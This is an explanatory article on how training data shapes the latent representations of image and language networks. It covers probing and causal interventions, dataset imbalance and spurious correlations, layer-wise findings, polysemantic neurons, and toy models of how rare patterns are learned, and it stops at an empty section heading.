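# Latent-space feature extraction in deep networks: how training data shapes the representation behind predictions

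## What a latent space is, and what counts as bias in it

A deep neural network is a sequence of simple functions called layers. The first layer turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph or the words of a sentence, into a list of numbers. Each later layer turns the previous layer's list into another, and the last layer gives the prediction. The list that a layer produces for an input is the input's latent representation at that layer, also called its "activation vector" or "embedding". Just as two numbers fix a point on a plane, 768 numbers fix a point in a space of 768 dimensions, so every input can be pictured as a point. The latent space of a layer is the space of all the vectors the layer can produce.

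"Latent" means hidden. Engineers choose how many layers a network has and how many numbers each layer produces, but they don't choose what those numbers represent. The network learns that from its training examples. If the examples contain an accidental regularity, the representation can include it along with useful features.

### From vector to prediction

Most classifiers split naturally before the final step. All the layers but the last form the feature extractor, which turns the input into a vector *h*. The last layer, the readout, turns *h* into one score per class:

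scores = *W h* + *b*

*W* contains a row of weights and *b* a constant for each class, so a class's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, plus its constant. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Language models end the same way, with one "class" for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary.

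An invented network sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, and its last representation has only two numbers. The first, *h*₁, grows with the amount of webbing visible on the bird's feet. The second, *h*₂, is positive when there is water behind the bird and negative when there is land. The waterbird row of *W* is (1, 1) with a constant of 0, and the landbird row is (−1, 0) with a constant of 0.5. A duck on a pond, with *h* = (1.5, 0.5), scores 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 as a waterbird and −1.5 + 0.5 = −1 as a landbird, which softmax converts to a 95% probability of waterbird. A duck in a field, with its feet half hidden by grass, has *h* = (0.5, −1.5). Its scores are −1 and 0, so the probability of waterbird drops to 27%. If the same half-hidden duck had the pond behind it, the probability would be 73%.

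Webbed feet and a watery background are features, meaning properties of the input that the network computes. In this toy case, each feature has its own number. If the linear account is right, a feature in a real network usually corresponds to a direction that involves many of the numbers.

The weights, in *W* and in every earlier layer, start out random. For each training example, a loss measures how badly the prediction missed. The usual loss for a classifier is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class, which is 0.05 for the duck on the pond and 1.3 for the duck in the field. Gradient descent calculates which way to change each weight to lower the average loss, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights that pulls each one towards zero unless the training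 data counteract it. Because the loss is averaged over examples, a kind of example that makes up 1% of the data contributes only 1% of the terms, and a network can have a very low average loss while doing badly on those examples.

### Decodable, dominant, used

People often say that a network "encodes" a property, such as a speaker's gender. This can mean that someone could recover the property from the representation, that the property accounts for much of the variation in the representation, or that the network's predictions depend on the property. Evidence for one of these claims is poor evidence for the others.

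The bird network can represent the background without using it in its predictions. If the landbird row changes from (−1, 0) to (−1, 1), *h*₂ adds the same amount to both scores. Softmax depends only on the difference between scores, so the background no longer affects the prediction, though it can still be read from *h*₂. If *h*₂ also ranges from −10 to 10 while *h*₁ stays between −1 and 1, the background accounts for nearly all the variance of the representation and still doesn't affect any prediction.

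The standard way to test whether a property can be decoded from a network's representations is to train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the property from them without changing the network. Alain and Bengio fitted a probe to each layer of deep image networks and found that the classes became easier to separate linearly with depth, as *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that it may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may also be detecting a related property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that works because the representation encodes the word's identity. The information may not even come from training. In *Learned feature representations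 are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) decoded a simple property from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. A failed probe doesn't prove that a property is absent, because the property may be present in a form that no linear classifier can recover, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes.

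Dominance is measured in the other direction, by using linear regression to predict the representation from the property and calculating the share of total variance explained. In the 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks to report two unrelated properties of a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The trained networks got both right on every test input. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up aimed at neuroscientists, reports that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the two directions of greatest variance would show two neat clusters, sorted by the easy property, and someone looking at it might well conclude that the network computed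 nothing else.

Rarity has a similar effect. A property present in 10% of the training examples accounted for less variance in the latent space than an equally difficult one present in 50%, even though accuracy was again perfect on both. So how often a property appears in the training data can change the latent space without changing the test scores.

The network still used the hard property, even though it represented it weakly. When the researchers pushed the representations along that property's direction, the network's answers about it flipped, while its answers about the easy property stayed the same unless the push was very large. This kind of intervention directly tests whether a network uses the information it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends that, after any successful decoding, researchers routinely remove or change the decoded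 information and check whether the later computation changes as expected.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied the test to BERT, an early language model. They erased linguistic properties from its final representations and measured how well it still predicted words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 59% of the time. Yet erasing that information left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Erasing the fine-grained part of speech (singular noun, past-tense verb and so on) cut accuracy to 12%.

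The second of these results was exaggerated. The erasure method removed 585 directions from the representation, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy to 56%. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with two more precise methods that remove only 45 directions. Accuracy fell to 65% with one and 71% with the other, while removing 45 random directions barely lowered it. So BERT does use part of speech, but less heavily than the first figures suggested. The data for phrase starts were no longer available, so that half of the contrast rests on the original experiment, and Elazar and colleagues themselves pointed out that an earlier layer may already have used the information.

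Even a single probe can mix features that the network uses with others that it does not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the direction of a probe that reads truth and falsehood from Gemma 2, a Google language model with nine billion weights, into smaller features. Some of these contributed heavily to the probe and also, by a gradient-based estimate, affected the model's own true-or-false answer. Deleting them flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that contributed heavily only to the probe and 1% for random features. When the researchers picked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5%, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

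### Four ways for data to be lopsided

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give a useful way to see how an uneven dataset tilts a prediction. They describe an input *x* by its core features, which define the label *y*, and by an attribute *a*, which does not. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

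The first factor is the legitimate evidence. The other two depend on how the dataset happens to be made up.

Class imbalance, where some classes are much rarer than others, affects the last factor, *P(y)*. If a wildlife camera has recorded 10,000 deer and 50 lynxes, a network trained on its pictures will tend to label a blurred animal a deer.

A rare group is a kind of input with few examples in the training data, whatever their label. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, come from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) cites work showing that a classifier trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising categories such as "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America and Western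 Europe. Grooms in Pakistan and India dress differently, and the training data included few pictures of them.

A spurious correlation arises when a property such as the background tends to occur with a particular label, and so shifts the odds of that label. Suppose a quarter of the birds in a training set are waterbirds, and 95% of birds of each type appear against their usual background. If a bird is too blurred to identify by its body, the odds that it is a waterbird are 1 to 3 before considering the background. A land background multiplies those odds by 5/95, giving 1 to 57, or a probability of less than 2%. This is correct for that training set but can be wrong where birds and backgrounds are no longer paired this way. A network that relies on the background like this has learned a shortcut. The example is based on the Waterbirds dataset, which has 4,795 training images. The largest combination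 of bird and background has 3,498 images, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56. A network can misclassify all 56 and still get nearly 99% of the training set right, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination the model handles worst.

In text and captioned images, where nobody has assigned labels, the problem appears as skewed co-occurrence. If "nurse" appears near "she" nine times as often as near "he", a language model that must fill in the pronoun with no other clue does best on average by giving "she" nine times the probability of "he". Every word is both a target to predict and context for predicting other words, so no single table of group sizes describes the skew.

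Real datasets usually combine several of these. Waterbirds, for example, has a rare class, a rare group and a spurious correlation. The distinction still matters in practice. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 training methods on 12 datasets, and found that the methods improved results for some kinds of imbalance but not for others.

### When imbalance becomes unfair treatment

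Statistical bias is a systematic distortion, an error that does not balance out over many cases, and it need not involve people. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) stress that it can arise without any prejudice or intent to discriminate, in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US standards agency NIST. Unfair treatment is a separate concept from statistical bias. According to their summary, US courts recognise two forms: disparate treatment, where a decision treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and disparate impact, where a policy that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group.

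A statistical imbalance leads to unfair treatment when the scarce or correlated property identifies a group of people, the model's outputs are worse for that group because of it, and those outputs affect something of value, such as a loan or a diagnosis. The portrayal itself can also be harmful, as when a search engine shows advertisements about criminal records alongside African American names, even if nobody is denied a loan as a result.

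Sampling the population faithfully does not prevent this. Suresh and Guttag note that a group making up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of a perfect sample, and the model will probably still be less reliable for it. Unfairness can also arise when there is plenty of data. They imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles too often. She collects more pictures of women, and the problem lessens. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates and underrates women. He also collects more examples of women, but this doesn't help, because his training labels are ratings by people who underrated women.

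The two cases would probably look different in latent space as well. Computing gender, or something close to it, helps the hiring model make its predictions. The smile detector may have no gender feature worth finding. It may simply never have learned a feature that would help it recognise the smiles it misses, and probing for gender will not reveal that gap.

Even when the data are accurate, there is still a question of what the model should do with them. In 2018, 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives were women. Measuring the dataset can't determine whether an image search for "CEO" should return 5% women, because that is a question about values.

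### Two senses of "localise"

Localising a bias can mean finding the part of the network that carries it or the training data that caused it. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the first component attribution and the second data attribution. In the bird network, the component is the weight that links *h*₂ to the waterbird score, and the cause in the data is the shortage of waterbirds photographed on land. A researcher could find either without the other, and they suggest different repairs: editing the weight or collecting more pictures of waterbirds on land.

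Component attribution typically involves switching off a layer, a neuron or a connection, or replacing its activity with activity from another input, and measuring how the output changes. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026), a study of "us versus them" bias in language models, scores every connection by its estimated contribution to a measure of the bias, then switches off all but the highest-scoring ones. The bias is localised if the few remaining connections reproduce most of it, and spread across the network if they do not.

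The reference method for data attribution is to leave out one training example, retrain the network, and compare. This requires a full training run per example, so researchers mostly use approximations. Influence functions, for instance, estimate the effect of leaving an example out from the gradients and curvature of the loss. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that they work less well in large language models, where the effect of one example is spread so thinly over the weights that noise obscures it. The paper traces gradients through the representations instead. Biases that come from frequencies are also hard to attribute, because no single example is responsible for them. Deleting one of ten thousand sentences that pair "nurse" with "she" will hardly change the model, so finding the cause requires removing or reweighting a whole set of sentences together.

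## How convolutional and transformer layers compute the representation

Most image classifiers are convolutional networks or transformers, and nearly all large language models are transformers. A convolutional network first combines neighbouring pixels, and later layers draw on progressively larger areas of the image. In a transformer, distant parts of the input can affect each other from the first layer.

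### A convolutional network, from pixels to vector

A convolutional network starts by sliding filters, which are small grids of learned weights, across an image's grid of pixel values. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products, usually with a constant. The sums form a new grid, the filter's feature map, which has high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern.

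The 4-by-4 image below is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right. The 2-by-2 filter subtracts the pixels under its left column from those under its right column:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix} \ast \begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&2&0\\0&2&0\\0&2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

On the dark side every product is zero, and on the bright side the negative products cancel the positive ones. Where the filter straddles the edge, each of its two rows contributes 1, so the sum is 2. The feature map is therefore nonzero only at the edge.

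The layer then applies a nonlinearity, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. An edge from bright to dark would produce −2 in this map, which ReLU would change to 0, so the layer needs a second filter to detect that kind of edge. Without nonlinearities, a stack of such layers could compute only a weighted sum of the pixels.

Pooling then shrinks the map, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. A filter in the next layer covers a small window across all the previous feature maps, so it can respond to combinations, such as a vertical edge meeting a horizontal one. Its receptive field, the area of the original image that can affect its output, is also larger. With 3-by-3 filters and no pooling, the receptive field is 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 7 after three, and pooling makes it grow faster.

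ResNet-50, an image classifier, ends with 2,048 feature maps, each 7 by 7 for a standard-size image. The network averages each map into one number, and these 2,048 numbers form the vector *h* that the readout turns into class scores.

Averaging discards position. The edge map above averages 6/9, or 0.67. If the edge moves one column to the left, the 2s move with it and the average stays the same. Averaging also favours features that cover a large area. If a filter for water outputs 1 at 30 of the 49 positions, it averages 0.61, while a filter that outputs 1 at only one position, on a webbed foot, averages 0.02. Training can compensate for this thirtyfold difference by strengthening the second filter or its readout weight.

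### A transformer, from tokens to probabilities

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, one for each piece of the input. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and looks up a learned vector for each. An image transformer cuts the picture into patches. ViT-B/16, a common one, divides a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a learned matrix converts each patch into 768 numbers. Both kinds of model also need position information, because attention alone does not use the order of the vectors.

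The vectors pass through a stack of blocks (12 in ViT-B/16), each made up of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between positions. Learned matrices compute a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v* from each vector. The output at position *i* is a weighted average of the values, and a value gets more weight the better its key matches the query:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

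Here *d* is the number of entries in each query vector. Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores from growing as *d* increases.

Suppose a model represents each word as two numbers, the first for water and the second for money, and its input is "river bank". The vector for "bank" starts as (0, 2). The query for "bank" is (2, 1), and the keys are (1, 1) for "river" and (1, 0) for "bank". The dot products of the query with these keys are 3 and 2. Dividing by √2 gives 2.12 and 1.41, which softmax converts into weights of 0.67 for "river" and 0.33 for "bank". If the values are (3, 0) for "river" and (0, 3) for "bank", their weighted average is about (2, 1).

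The network adds this output to the existing vector, giving (0, 2) + (2, 1) = (2, 3). A real attention layer computes several such averages in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own matrices. In image transformers, every position can contribute to every other, but in models that generate text, a token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens.

The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant, applies a nonlinearity, and adds a fixed output vector scaled by the result. Suppose a neuron has weights (1, 0), a constant of −1 and an output vector of (2, −1). For the vector (2, 3), its activation is 2 − 1 = 1, so it adds (2, −1) and the vector becomes (4, 2). Without the information about the river that attention brought in, the vector would still be (0, 2) and the neuron's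 activation would be zero.

Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. One block updates it twice:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{attention}(\text{norm}(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{feedforward}(\text{norm}(x))$$

The function "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size before each step. The final vector is the initial embedding plus the outputs of every attention and feed-forward layer. ResNet-50 has a similar structure. Each of its blocks adds its output to its input, which is why it is called a "residual network".

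To predict the next token, a language model normalises the final vector at the last position, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each token, and converts the scores to probabilities with softmax. The toy model skips the normalisation, and its unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "flooded" and (0, 1) for "lent". The final vector (4, 2) therefore gives scores of 4 and 2, and "flooded" gets a probability of 88%. Applying the same matrix and softmax to the earlier vectors gives "flooded" 12% before the attention step and 27% after it. This method is called the logit lens, and it works because every layer adds to the same stream.

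### What researchers have found at each depth

Early studies of image networks relied on pictures, such as those produced by feature visualisation, which adjusts a synthetic image until it activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) traces the history of this method. The pictures suggested a progression from edges and textures to parts and whole objects, but they did not measure how much each layer represented. Probes measure this, and researchers can fit the same probe at every depth.

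Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, probed every layer of a ViT-B/16 that had been trained only to classify images. One probe predicted whether a patch contained an object boundary. Its average precision rose from 0.46 on the initial patch vectors to 0.82 after three blocks and 0.83 after five, then fell to 0.62 after the last. Random guesses would score about 0.33, and probes on the same network with random weights scored about 0.60 at most depths, so hardly any of the gain from training remained after the last block.

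A second probe estimated each patch's distance from the camera. Its average error was 1.13 metres at the start, 0.875 after block 5 and 0.99 after block 12. Sanghavi places the best result at block 8 and argues that distance emerges two or three layers later than boundaries because it requires information from the whole image. But the errors at blocks 5 and 8 were the same to three digits, so the delay is doubtful. The decline in both properties at the end is clearer, and it makes sense because the last block has to separate classes.

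In language models, the unembedding matrix can show which word each layer favours. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) uses the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that first applies a learned correction to each layer's vector. In Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, over 75% of the top-ranked tokens at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with 33% of the final predictions. About 80% of those first-layer choices had changed by the last layer.

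Early layers have little context, so favouring frequent tokens minimises the average error, and the token frequencies of the training data are easiest to see there. The lens could exaggerate this pattern, because its correction is trained to match the final predictions and would itself learn to favour frequent tokens where the vector is uninformative. Gupta and colleagues ran further tests to check that the lens's output reflected the early layers.

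They also tested the effect of depth without the lens, using activation patching, which replaces a model's activity on one input with its activity on another. They took vectors from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and inserted them while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they inserted the vectors at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted them at a late layer. The vectors in the early layers were therefore not yet tied to a particular set of answers.

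Some properties of a word become harder to recover from a language model's deeper layers, while others remain easy to recover. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 language models for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, accuracy on inflection stayed between about 90% and 100% at every layer, while accuracy on the dictionary form started at 80% to 100% and declined. In Turkish, accuracy on the dictionary form dropped from 95% to 25%. Rare words and rare inflections accounted for most of the errors.

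A probe can also succeed by memorising, so they trained identical probes on random labels, one per word form. For inflection, probes were 40 to 60 percentage points more accurate with real labels than with random ones. For dictionary forms the difference was close to zero, so the early accuracy may show only that each word still had its own recognisable vector.

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied how DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights, represents grammar and meaning across its layers in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. They compared sentences that share a grammatical pattern but not a meaning, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars". They also compared sentences with their paraphrases. Their similarity score depends on which sentences lie close together, and ranges from 0 for unrelated representations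 to 1 for matching nearest neighbours. The score for shared grammar exceeded 0.7 at every layer. The score for paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and clearly dropped only at the last layer.

Grammar and meaning were partly separable. Acevedo and colleagues isolated grammar by averaging the vectors of many sentences with the same grammatical pattern, and isolated meaning by averaging the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages. Removing the meaning component barely changed grammatical similarity, but removing the grammar component affected similarity of meaning. So a linear operation aimed at one property can also affect another.

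*Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that factual attributes can also be read from the middle layers, before the logit lens can decode them as words. The later layers appear to turn these attributes into words.

Depth can also make a feature's direction more consistent. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, trained small ResNets on pictures of coloured shapes and computed the vector from the average representation of a circle to that of a square, once for red objects and once for blue ones. The closer these two vectors are to parallel, the better a shape probe trained on red objects works on blue ones. The vectors were closer to parallel in deeper layers, as were the equivalent vectors in DINOv3, a large image transformer.

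The nonlinearities make the directions that represent concepts less consistent. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google language model, bypassing the nonlinearity in the last feed-forward layer made the directions more consistent for all 18 concepts tested, though probe accuracy on new cases rose by only about one percentage point.

### The most useful layer

The last layer may not be the best place to look for every property. In early probing experiments, Alain and Bengio found that classes became easier to separate with depth, but they tested convolutional networks on the same task the networks were trained for.

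Later layers compute everything from earlier ones, so, taken over all positions, they can't contain information about the input that the earlier layers lacked. They can only make the existing information easier to extract, or lose it. The best layer for extracting a given property of the input therefore depends on whether that property matters for the network's training task.

In language models, the best layer for extracting features usually lies past the middle. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared every layer's vectors on 32 text tasks, such as classifying and grouping documents, and found an intermediate layer that beat the last one on nearly every task. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) looked for signs of whether an answer was correct and found the best layer at 56–70% of the depth in five models. But that search started at about 60%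 of the depth, so it can't rule out a better layer nearer the input.

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, with over 144,000 trained probes. It covers the residual stream after each block and the intermediate results inside the block, such as the normalised vector that enters the feed-forward layer. In nine language models, the best depth was consistently between 50% and 70%. Probes on the normalised vector at 60% depth were more accurate than probes on the final residual stream in all nine, by 2.4 percentage points on average. The table gives the average accuracy over 24 classification tasks for the largest model in each family.

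| Model | Final residual stream | Residual stream at 60% depth | Normalised vector at 60% depth | Best location found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | 61.3% | 62.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | 62.6% | 64.2% | 64.3% |

The last column gives an upper limit, because the researchers picked each location by its test accuracy. In these three models, moving to a middle layer raised accuracy by about one point, and choosing the right vector inside the block added one to three more. A researcher who probes only the residual stream could underestimate what a layer makes available.

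The advantage of middle layers is less consistent in vision models. Skean and colleagues found it only in image transformers trained to predict the next patch, much as language models predict the next word. But in *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) also found it in other image transformers, and concluded that deep layers do worse mainly when test images differ from training images.

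The larger study supports this. Across 15 image transformers and 18 datasets, the final layer performed best most often, but usually when features came from the activations of its feed-forward neurons rather than its residual stream. As Odonnat and colleagues added more noise or blur to the test images, the best layer moved earlier in the network. When they trained a model further on a new dataset, accuracy on that dataset again rose steadily towards the last layers. So the later layers specialise in what the network most recently learned to predict.

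Engineers sometimes choose by convention which layer's output to use. Image-text models such as LLaVA pass the output of one fixed layer of an image network to a language model. This is commonly the second-to-last layer, although *Seeing Before Answering* (2026) cites evidence that earlier layers work better for certain tasks. The language model can't use image information that is missing from the chosen layer's output.

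### Why components and features do not line up

Convolutional and transformer layers both reuse their weights across positions. The edge filter applies the same four weights at all nine positions in the 4-by-4 image, and a transformer applies the same feed-forward neurons to every token. A classifier that depends too much on water in the background therefore has no weights that handle only the background. Weakening a filter that responds to water would weaken its response everywhere in every picture.

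The next unit to examine is the neuron (in a convolutional network, one filter's feature map). Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that early work treated neurons as detectors of single features, in the spirit of the "neuron doctrine" from brain research. But many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of neuron 1929 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, which responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. Under the definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this neuron is polysemantic only if changing its activity also affects the network's behaviour for both concepts, so a list of the images that activate it is not enough evidence.

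Rough measures make it hard to say how common such neurons are. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the 30% of neurons most active on positive film reviews with the 30% most active on negative ones in GPT-2, an early language model, and found an overlap of over 60%. That is twice the overlap expected by chance, but neurons that respond to film vocabulary would be in both groups because all the texts are film reviews.

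Gupta and Kumar collected the 50 image patches that most activated each ResNet-50 feature map and scored how clearly they split into distinct groups. Scores were higher in the last stage of the network than in the stage before it. One of the three parts of the score looks flawed because it compares the grouping of the patches before and after a random rotation of the data, which leaves all distances between points unchanged. Their intervention is more convincing. Pasting in a patch that matched one of a neuron's groups raised that neuron's activation more than pasting in unrelated patches did.

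Individual numbers in a residual stream are likely to mix features, because nothing in the computation ties a feature to a single number. An engineer could rotate all the vectors in the stream, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and leave the predictions unchanged. Neurons inside a feed-forward layer have distinct roles because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. Even there, a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap, which is known as superposition.

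Recent work suggests that feed-forward neurons are more informative than commonly thought. Instead of analyzing neurons directly, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to split a vector into many features, few of them active at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from neurons need no more components than those built from sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects.

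Even neurons with a clear role may work in groups that span many layers, because all the layers add to the same residual stream. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions in Llama-3.1-8B. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, and after "an" it promotes words that begin with a vowel. Setting all six to zero changed the probability of the model's preferred next word, which had averaged 0.57, by 0.42 on average. Zeroing six random neurons changed almost nothing.

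The researchers then zeroed all 86,016 feed-forward neurons in those six layers except the group and four others that rank among the most influential for more than 20% of text passages. The probability changed by just 0.08. Yet removing any single neuron in the group barely changed the prediction, because the others affected it in much the same way. A search that switches off one neuron at a time would therefore have missed all six neurons.

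The same redundancy makes a successful probe harder to interpret. A property readable from the stream at layer 20 may have been there since layer 5, or several layers may each have contributed part of it. Sanghavi tested this in the image transformer by replacing only the part of each vector that the distance probe reads. After a change in the middle layers, 76% of the effect on the probe remained one layer later, but after a change in the early layers, less than 5% remained two layers later. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes distance at each layer. Later layers could also represent distance along a different direction, where a probe would no longer detect the inserted change.

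Small groups like the one for "an" explain only part of what a language model does. Using groups of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could account for at least one layer's contribution to the next word on 10.3% of new text passages. The share fell to 3.3% when they required the explanation to cover at least twelve layers.

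## How training decides which features are learned and how strongly they are represented

The architecture limits what a network can compute. Which features it acquires, and how much of the latent space each one takes up, depends on training. Gradient descent moves the weights according to the gradient of the loss, which is an average over the *n* training examples:

$$\nabla L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla \ell_i$$

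Suppose 900 of 1,000 training examples contain one pattern and 100 contain another. If every example's gradient is equally large, the common pattern contributes nine times as much to the average gradient. But examples that the network already handles well have small gradients, so the rare pattern's share grows once the network has learned the common one. Frequency might therefore affect how soon a network learns a feature without affecting the finished network. We can see when this is true in very small networks.

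### A pattern in a fraction *p* of the examples

A simple example network has one input, one hidden unit, one output and no nonlinearity. The input is 1 in the fraction *p* of examples that contain a particular pattern and 0 in the rest, and the correct output equals the input. The network multiplies the input by a weight *u* and then by a weight *v*. Its output is *a* = *uv* when the pattern is present and 0 when it is absent, so *a* measures how far the network has learned the pattern, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

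Examples without the pattern cause no error. If the loss is half the squared error, its average is *p*(1 − *a*)²/2, and gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at these rates:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{p\,v\,(1-a)}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{p\,u\,(1-a)}{\tau}$$

Here *t* counts training steps and *τ* is one divided by the learning rate. If the two weights start equal they stay equal, so *a* = *u*² and *da/dt* = 2*u* · *du/dt*. Substituting the first equation gives

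$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{2p\,a(1-a)}{\tau}$$

Learning starts slowly because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, and both begin small. It speeds up as the weights grow, then slows again as the error disappears. From a starting value *a*₀, the time to reach half strength is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2p}\,\ln\frac{1-a_0}{a_0}$$

With *a*₀ = 0.001, the logarithm is 6.9, so a pattern in 90% of the examples reaches half strength after about 3.8*τ*, and a pattern in 10% of them after 34.5*τ*. At a learning rate of 0.01, that is roughly 380 steps for the common pattern and 3,450 for the rare one.

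A network with a single weight and no hidden unit would also learn the common pattern nine times as fast as the rare one, but the hidden unit separates the two patterns much more sharply in time. When the common pattern reaches half of its full strength, the rare one has reached 7% in the single-weight network and 0.2% in the network with the hidden unit. Stopping training at that point would leave almost no trace of the rare pattern in the network with the hidden unit.

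If training continues, both patterns reach full strength and the difference disappears. Weight decay makes it permanent. With decay of strength *d*, each weight also shrinks in proportion to its size, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{2a\,[\,p(1-a)-d\,]}{\tau}$$

Learning stops when *p*(1 − *a*) = *d*, which means *a* = 1 − *d/p*. At that point, the remaining error on each example, multiplied by the pattern's frequency, equals the decay, so the error is smaller for common patterns than for rare ones. If *p* is below *d*, then *p*(1 − *a*) − *d* is negative for every positive *a*, and the pattern fades to zero however long training lasts.

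The table compares three patterns, with *d* = 0.05 in the last two columns. The single-weight network settles at *p*/(*p* + *d*), so it weakens a rare pattern but never deletes it.

| Share of examples with the pattern | Time to half strength, no decay | Final strength with a hidden unit | Final strength with a single weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.8*τ* | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 34.5*τ* | 0.50 | 0.67 |
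| 4% | 86.3*τ* | 0 | 0.44 |

Engineers usually choose a much weaker decay. With *d* = 0.0001, the cutoff in this network is one example in 10,000, so the effect matters mainly for very rare patterns. (Whole classes can also collapse together in the last layer when they are rare enough.)

A larger input can also make up for a lower frequency. If the input is *c* instead of 1 when the pattern is present, the same derivation gives a learning speed proportional to *pc*². A pattern of size 3 in 10% of the examples is therefore learned as fast as a pattern of size 1 in 90% of them. This is one reason a background that fills most of a picture is easier to learn than a bird's foot.

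### The strongest correlations come first

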